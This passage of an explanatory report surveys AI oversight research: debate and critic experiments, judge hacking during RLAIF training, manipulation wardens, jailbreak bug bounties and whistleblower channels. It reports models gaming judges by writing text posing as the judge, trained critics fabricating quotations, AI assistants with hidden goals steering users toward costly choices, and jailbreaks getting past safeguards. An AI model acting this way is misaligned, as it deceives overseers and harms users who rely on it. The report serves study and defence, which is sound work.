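| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

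The critic clearly helped for three pairings and made no measurable difference for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the size of the gains is less certain than which pairings benefited.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. On the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge endorsed fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of right solutions it rejected stayed roughly flat. At the payments company, the same reduction would stop about four or five of the 50 faulty changes in every 1,000. But a rise of one percentage point in false rejections would block nine or ten more of the 950 good changes. Such a rise matters much less in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, because their proposers failed on 26% to 40% of problems.

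They attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat an objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings that didn't gain, the critic was only about as accurate as the judge working alone. The judges in those pairings also checked less when a critic was present, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them wasn't enough, since that was true of the models in all five pairings.

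Since both conditions failed on the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which one matters more. It also doesn't establish how much the judge contributes. On the successful pairings, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well. Independent checking would matter more if the critic had a reason to mislead, and these critics had none. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions, whereas CriticGPT's best-known fault was inventing problems.

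A single critique usually led the judge to the same verdict as a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the two rounds of argument and showed the judge only the solution and the critic's opening statement, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same on the successful pairings. For a company that wants one verdict per output, a single critique is much cheaper than a full debate.

### People with prior beliefs

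People may be harder to help than models because they often already have an opinion. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three short turns each, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic airliners had existed.

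Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group, a drop well within chance. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Because this group began below 50%, even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. Another group read debates before discussing them with other participants, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% from the reading alone. This increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups together make a real benefit likely.

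People's confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. Of all the people who read a debate on the statement they were judging, 28% reported at least 85% confidence, and that group was right 75% of the time. An overseer could accept those verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

The consultant in this experiment had to argue for the false statement half the time, which makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. AI systems that people actually use are right more often than that, so someone who always accepts their answers may do fairly well. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people against this tougher standard. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot was right on exactly three of the four,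 but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before talking to the chatbot. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. Accepting the chatbot's answer every time would have scored 75%. The arguments did help on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, with no comparable loss on the rest. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the results with model judges, where an opponent also helped most when the answer was wrong. When an AI is usually right, that help can't raise overall accuracy much. The arguments may still be worthwhile if false acceptances do much more harm than false rejections.

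The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them first read an AI's answer and its reasoning. One group also received an AI-written list of points to research and scored 73%, while the other scored 74%. The AI alone was right on 75% of the questions. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Participants were therefore no more accurate after 20 minutes of work per question than if they had simply accepted the AI's answers, which is a warning for anyone who designs an approval step that requires a lot of work.

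### Rhetoric and speaking order

A debater can also win for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias by making them longer, filling them with jargon, adding logical fallacies, or relying on a first impression.

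The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The four techniques had similar effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts might find more effective techniques.

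Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but its cause is uncertain. The experiment used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed within each, so the suspects whose accusers spoke first may have looked guiltier regardless of order. Swapping the order and showing the same debate to a second group would show whether speaking order caused the gap.

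Only about 30% of judges could say which side had used the manipulation, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A checklist that pointed judges to such evidence might help, although those who looked for it unprompted may have been better judges anyway.

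### Model judges and panels

Companies would like to use models as judges because human time is scarce. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates before several models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B's drop from 72.3% to 47.5% was too large to be chance. The models started with far more correct answers than the human participants, so debate had fewer errors to correct and could turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

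To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Starting accuracy then fell to around 50%. Debate raised it significantly for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 7 and 10 points, and barely changed it for the other three large models. For Claude Sonnet 4, reading a debate made judges with false beliefs slightly less accurate. Whether a model judge benefits from debate seems to depend on the model, so a company would have to test its own model.

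Using more human judges improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate answers into group votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Collecting votes is also easier than arranging a meeting.

Panels of models gained less because their members tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether an answer is right. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. When models discussed the answer, they did worse than the strongest of them did alone, though the paper tried only one discussion format.

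Discussion between copies of one model can move them toward the wrong answer. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues found that a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite tendency, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. If a company wants a second model to challenge the first, it should probably choose one from a different developer.

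### Training against the judge

The debaters in these experiments did not learn from the verdicts. Training a model on verdicts gives it an incentive to look for the judge's weaknesses. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task. In *judge hacking*, a model does this by exploiting errors in a judge's verdicts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models trained on maths easily learn to exploit model judges that have had no special preparation. The solutions that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong ones, which a filter for suspicious phrases would miss.

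Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the score. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model writes a solution, the judge votes on it eight times, and the score is the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which writes an objection to the solution before the vote. The critic's score is the share of votes against.

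Without a critic, the model's score kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages written as if by the judge or an opponent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct answers for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues describe this as recovering 45% of the gap, which amounts to about two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the small gain because, on a task without known answers, nobody can see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop.

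In early runs the critic could write as much as it liked, and it soon won almost every debate with long objections that swayed the judge. A limit of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for going over, fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge by default unless something restrains them. But the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error in full. The result is a clear exception to the idea that challenges should be as easy as possible, since the setup needed a little friction on the critic to work.

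The critic also had no incentive to confirm correct solutions. Its instructions told it to do so, but its score depended only on votes against solutions. It often conceded at the start of training but rarely did by the end. Some of its objections identified real gaps, while others were about ambiguous wording in the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

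Letting the solver reply helped against these bluffs. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without one. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, but their critics hadn't been trained to win. A right of reply is probably worth adding only when the critic gains from false challenges.

In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though it learned to recognise correct solutions when trained only for that. A good critic therefore doesn't guarantee a good verdict if the judge is inconsistent or rarely changes its verdict. Debate training also took more steps than ordinary training, and the experiment covered only problems with a checkable final answer. On other questions, the judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from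 a merely persuasive one.

### Letting the debaters agree

Debate usually forces each side to keep its position, even after hearing a good argument against it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the debaters change their positions. They collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. In their method, the models look for the *crux*, the premise or step behind their disagreement, and each can adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gives the final answer.

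The weak judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. When the two models wrote separate arguments with no exchange between them, the judge scored 57.0%, so on average it was less accurate with debate than with independent arguments.

The results look less favorable when compared with the models' own accuracy. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. A user would need to know which model that was, but might be able to tell from past results.

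Collaboration also leaves the judge little to do. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and in the cases Jiang and colleagues examined, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. More than a third of final answers were still wrong, mostly because both models had agreed on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap". Once the models agreed, neither challenged the answer the judge had to endorse. With stronger judges, collaboration lost its advantage and debate did slightly better.

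The method also depends on honest models. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that debate would be just as vulnerable if one model didn't. Two copies of a dishonest model could immediately agree on a false answer. But the experiment suggests that making models that people have reason to trust defend fixed positions discards useful information, because how readily a model concedes is evidence.

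### A warden for conversations

A critic can also protect a user from the AI they are talking to. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it suspects manipulation. The warden can't block messages, so the user still makes the decision. The user gets the warning without any effort and can ignore it just as easily.

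In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, how much access to give a coding agent, which business plan to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with a high broker's fee. The AI achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant.

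The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, users made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. Some false alarms did little harm, because users who became wary of giving a coding agent access to a folder often offered to upload the particular files it needed.

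Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If 1% of 10,000 conversations were manipulative, a warden with these error rates would prevent about 35 successful manipulations and spoil about 850 good decisions. It would be worthwhile only if a successful manipulation did at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled decision. If the two were equally harmful, about one conversation in five would have to be manipulative for the warden to be worthwhile. A bank might reasonably use a warden for large transfers but not for questions about opening hours.

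Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a model took the user's place. In the main comparison, wardens reduced successful manipulation from 34.7% to 12.3%, but they also made honest advice succeed 14.8 percentage points less often. A warden no more capable than the model it protected cut manipulation to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, a critic no better than the judge was useless. A warden may have an easier job because it can recognise pressure or a suspicious request without knowing which decision is best. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though several wardens did better.

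## Red-teaming and bug bounties: paying people to find failures

In *red-teaming*, people look for failures by attacking a system as a hostile user might, often before its release, whereas critics and wardens challenge an AI's outputs as they appear. A *bug bounty* pays outsiders for the failures they find this way. Both methods are attractive because a single failure can disprove a claim that no amount of testing could prove.

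### What clean tests can show

Suppose the payments company says that its program never charges a customer twice. One double charge that the engineers can reproduce disproves the claim. To show that the claim is true, the company needs an argument that covers every case, such as a formal proof, because even after a million correct charges the next one could fail.

The failure has to be reproducible because reports of failure can also be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5, and a researcher later shared examples meant to show that its safeguards had failed. According to the SecurityWeek editor Eduard Kovacs, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of these outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

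Clean tests can still show that failures are rare. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n independent tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is called the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. If the company handles a million payments a day, that still allows up to 1,000 double charges a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three million clean tests.

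The rule assumes that the tests are random draws from the inputs the program will meet in use, but attackers choose their inputs. If one input in ten million makes the program pay out twice, 3,000 random tests have a 0.03% chance of including it. A fraudster who finds that input can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate in use depends on how often they do.

Red-teamers deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, so an hour of their work can reveal more than an hour of random testing. But their attempts are not independent, because each person tends to try similar things and testers learn from each other. So a company can't treat 3,000 failed attacks as 3,000 independent trials and report a failure rate below 0.1%.

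### A bounty from scope to retest

The company first sets the scope, meaning the failures it will accept reports about. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Eleven policies mentioned *jailbreaks*, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and only three of those accepted reports about them. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent fully. The first reason makes sense for ordinary security flaws, where the aim is to protect users from each other, but not for a model that might help its own user build a weapon. On the second, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already argued that a bounty can be worth paying even when no fix is ready, because users benefit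 from accurate information about a system's limits.

Testers also need legal protection, since trying to get harmful outputs from a model usually breaks its terms of use. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and sometimes not to close their accounts either. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, warn that these clauses may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they have relevant experience but also a stake in the matter.

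The next obstacle is the report form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Recipients want details such as the model version and how the tester accessed it so they can sort reports quickly, but every extra question discourages some people from reporting. The work multiplies when a flaw affects models from several companies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more.

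The company then tries to reproduce the failure. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of an outsider hijacking a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves the adjudicator a lot of effort. A failure that occurs half the time has a 97% chance of appearing within five attempts, but one that occurs 10% of the time takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing. The rarer failure could still do a lot of damage, since an attacker who tried it on 1,000 users would succeed with about 100 of them.

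Severity determines how urgently the company responds and usually how much it pays. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The company illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model would have scored highly for finding Log4Shell before anyone else could, but would score zero for finding it today because every security scanner already detects it. The challenger therefore has to show that the safeguards failed and that the failure gave attackers something new.

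Under the draft, graders can raise the calculated severity but never lower it, which favours the challenger. But the scores behind the calculation depend on the judgement of the developer, which has a reputation to protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers generally grade jailbreaks against rubrics that testers can't see, and that a flaw one company considers critical may seem minor to another.

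Bounties usually pay only for findings, so a tester who finds nothing earns nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten of its biology and chemistry questions answered with a single jailbreak. A tester with a 1% chance of winning could expect $250, or roughly $10 an hour for 26 hours of work, which was about the average time spent in an earlier Anthropic programme. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success, but the offer would mainly have appealed to people who were confident of winning or already interested in the problem.

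Finally, the company fixes the flaw and tests the system again. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fix made after researchers at Amazon got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses, and it now blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests, so the fix reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections. A retest should measure both. It should also cover variations on the reported attack, because blocking one example is easier than removing the weakness behind it.

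### What the laboratories offer, and what they have found

The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2025 and 2026 differ greatly in who can enter and what they pay.

| Programme | What it looks for | Who can take part | Top reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Invited testers | $25,000 |
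| OpenAI, August 2025 | Biology and chemistry jailbreaks of GPT-5 | Accepted applicants | $25,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, account abuse | Researchers who apply | $7,500 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None |
| OpenAI security bounty, rates from November 2026 | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software | Independent researchers | $172,000 |

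The largest rewards are for conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI offers a base payment of $100,000 for an exceptional finding and more for high-quality reports. By March 2026 this programme had rewarded 409 issues in about three years, or around 12 a month, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty to Catch AI Abuse*. Safety issues earn at most $7,500, and reports must include clear steps for dealing with the problem, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The higher pay for security flaws could reflect greater harm, but such flaws are also easier to verify and fix.

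Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for an earlier bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, and none of them found one. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The range is wide because the estimate relies on surveys in which testers reported their own hours. Anthropic paid $50 per survey response and just under $3,000 in total, so there were fewer than 60 responses.

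A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the company defines success. In a later bounty, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a response counted as a success only if it scored at least half as well as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack that reached 45% of that model's score on all eight test questions would have counted as a complete failure. Some threshold is necessary because a vague answer may be useless to an attacker, but readers need to know what it was.

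### Protecting and sharing outside reports

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and other institutions proposed a disclosure system for people who don't work for the developer or have its approval to test. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises their three recommendations:

- Testers would use a standard report form and follow good-faith rules, such as doing no harm to users and protecting their privacy.
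- Developers would offer a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would keep track of known flaws and pass them on to every affected developer.

In software security, a coordination centre called CERT/CC has accepted reports of flaws since 1988 and helped the affected companies agree on fixes and publication dates. A shared centre would be useful for AI too, because a flaw in one model often appears in others. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer.

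FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a first attempt to build the reporting part. Three yes-or-no questions determine which parts of the form a person sees. Only six fields are compulsory, which keeps the minimum effort low, but people who want to give more detail can fill in up to 30. They can then send the report to several organisations at once. At its release the system was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

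Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 comes closest to what the researchers asked for. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding at a time agreed with Anthropic. But the programme covers only cyberattacks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, Anthropic and OpenAI still require testers to apply and sign an agreement, and Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. There is a good case for secrecy before a fix, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a time limit would address this danger and that permanent silence mostly protects the company's reputation.

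Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting them instead, but when Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak in October 2025, he received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies fear liability, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them.

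### When finding nothing becomes a selling point

Red-teaming is meant to make challenges easier, but a company can also use an exercise that finds no major failure to endorse its product. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a bounty lasting over 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak and other outside testers had found no critical bypass, "underscoring the robustness" of the safeguards. Quartz (2026) reported thousands of further hours of testing by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, with the same result. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model because of the Amazon researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1.

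The Amazon report did not refute the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered the bypass minor and found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. It had also said at launch that probably no model can be made completely immune to jailbreaks. But "no universal jailbreak found" is a much narrower claim than "robust", and the two are easy to confuse.

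A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of safety than its length suggests. If testers needed 400 hours on average to find one, a 1,000-hour bounty would still miss it about 8% of the time, assuming a constant chance of success per hour. Ten attackers working full time would put in 400 hours in a week. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a success rule out, at 95% confidence, only average search times below about 330 hours, and only for attackers no better than the testers.

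A clean result is more reassuring if the testers were likely to find any flaw that existed. Suppose one in five comparable systems has a universal jailbreak, so the odds that this one does are 1 to 4. If the testers would find it 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the odds to 1 to 40. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the odds fall to 1 to 5. A company could estimate the testers' ability by giving them a version with a known weakness, much as OpenAI planted bugs to test its code critic. Without such a check, a company could easily get a clean result by choosing weak testers, a short deadline or a narrow scope.

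An exercise that finds nothing still provides evidence if the testers are skilled and have a real chance of a reward. But the developer usually chooses the testers, judges their reports and announces the result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warned in 2020 that bounties with private submissions give little assurance unless the company has explicit rules for handling those submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity rubrics, run their programmes all year, and let testers appeal to an independent expert. Valid findings would then be harder to dismiss, because senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert and the company would have to include it in published statistics.

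## Reporting channels for staff, users and the public

Bounty testers try to break a system from outside. Employees may know things that no outside attack would reveal, such as a skipped safety test or a bad result left out of a report, but they risk much more by reporting them. Users and other members of the public risk less, but they often don't know whom to tell.

### What a report costs the reporter

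Someone who wants to report a concern first has to find the channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight AI companies' policies from 0 to 10. Google had the best overall score, 4.9, but scored only 2 for how easily the people covered by its policy could access it. Publishing the policy would remove most of this difficulty.

Evidence is hard to collect, especially about a danger that hasn't caused any harm yet, and collecting it can get the reporter into trouble. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes taking company documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects the person who does it. A rule that protects anyone who reasonably believes their report, even if they are mistaken, makes reporting easier and less risky because they can leave the investigation to someone with better access.

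Anonymity reduces the risk of exposure, but the details in a report can still identify the person who made it. If six people attended the meeting where a manager waived a test, the company can narrow its search to those six. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's AI safety law, warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters and that the law doesn't explicitly stop them from trying.

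If the employer does find out, the reporter needs protection from dismissal, but the reason for a firing can be very hard to prove. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that the firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't easily tell what happened, and neither can colleagues deciding whether to raise their own concerns.

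Contracts can make reporting expensive even for former employees. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and, according to The Information, has since dropped the policy. Even a 5% chance of losing that much is an expected cost of about $100,000. A law can reduce that cost by making such terms unenforceable against people who report.

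A duty to reply addresses a less obvious obstacle to reporting. A reporter who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or ignored it, so they don't know whether to go to a regulator. People are also less likely to report if they expect no answer, much as Tong's warehouse robot doesn't send questions to an operator who will ignore them.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

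American aviation has tried to reduce these burdens since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which takes reports of near misses and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else with a safety concern. NASA says the system has received over 2 million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. Pilots have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it can't fine them or suspend their licences.

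The FAA also gives reporters limited immunity. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows the pilot is unfit to fly. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. Air traffic controllers can file reports too, but a separate programme covers them (NASA, 2017). The immunity gives a pilot who has just made a mistake a reason to report it, because staying silent means giving up protection.

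Each report gets a time stamp, which helps the pilot prove when they filed it. Two expert analysts read it within three to five days, according to NASA (2021). They look for urgent hazards, code the contents, and remove anything that could identify the reporter before adding the report to a searchable database. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that seven categories of issue require immediate action. A report in one of these can trigger an alert to the FAA or another organisation.

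By September 2017, the system had received about 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 alerts, or one for every 234 reports. For 2023, General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) projected over 100,000 reports and about 243 alerts, or one for every 410 or so. These ratios show how much reading goes into each alert, but not what share of the reports are accurate, since an accurate report may describe a hazard that needs no urgent action. In 2017, about 378 reports arrived every working day. If two analysts each spent ten minutes reading every report, the work would occupy about 16 analysts full time.

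The reports can't show how often things go wrong, because they are voluntary and their number also depends on how many people notice a problem, know about the system and want immunity. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. For example, NASA expected 52% more reports in 2023 than in 2020, but the pandemic had cut air traffic so sharply in 2020 that the increase is little evidence of a change in safety. Airlines' own monitoring can also change the numbers, because some programmes encourage crews to write a report whenever flight data trigger an alert.

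### Who can report what about AI

None of the main AI reporting channels offers comparable immunity to people who report their own mistakes. They mostly protect people who report on their employer, and they differ in whom they cover. The federal bill in the table is not law.

| Channel | Who may report | About what | To whom | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, dangers | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Ban on retaliation, enforceable in court |
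| California's SB 53, violations | Any employee | Breaches of the law | Government agencies, managers | Same |
| EU whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to an AI provider | Breaches of the AI Act | EU AI Office | Anonymity, and EU whistleblower law from August 2026 |
| EU complaints tool | Users and other outsiders | Breaches of the AI Act | EU AI Office | No anonymity |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, mishandled dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay |
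| OpenAI's policy | Staff and contractors | Misconduct, AI safety concerns | Compliance team | Anonymous line, company's promise |
| Anthropic's published policy | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Breaches of its scaling policy | Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous line, company's promise |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near-harm from AI | Database editors | None |

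### California and the EU

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lets safety staff report a danger even when nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger comes from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. LawAI objects that such figures are very hard to estimate in advance and that a risk to 49 people apparently wouldn't count. A cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out wouldn't count either, however large it was.

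Other employees have a second route, because the law also puts duties on the company. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. Suppose an accountant learns that thieves stole a model and used it to destroy a customer's data, and that three weeks later the company still hasn't told the state. She may not count as safety staff, but she can report the company's failure to notify the state as a breach of the law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that this failure occurred, which is much easier to establish than how many people a model might kill.

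The law also forbids contracts that stop employees from making these disclosures, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue and, under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, recover attorney's fees if they win. But the state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 per violation, 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, even though AI companies often use them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

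Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. LawAI points out that staff may use the channel if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reported an honest hunch could therefore have no claim under that rule if the company identified and punished them.

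It is too early to judge how much the incident rules reveal, because the Office of Emergency Services will not publish its first anonymised annual summary until 2027.

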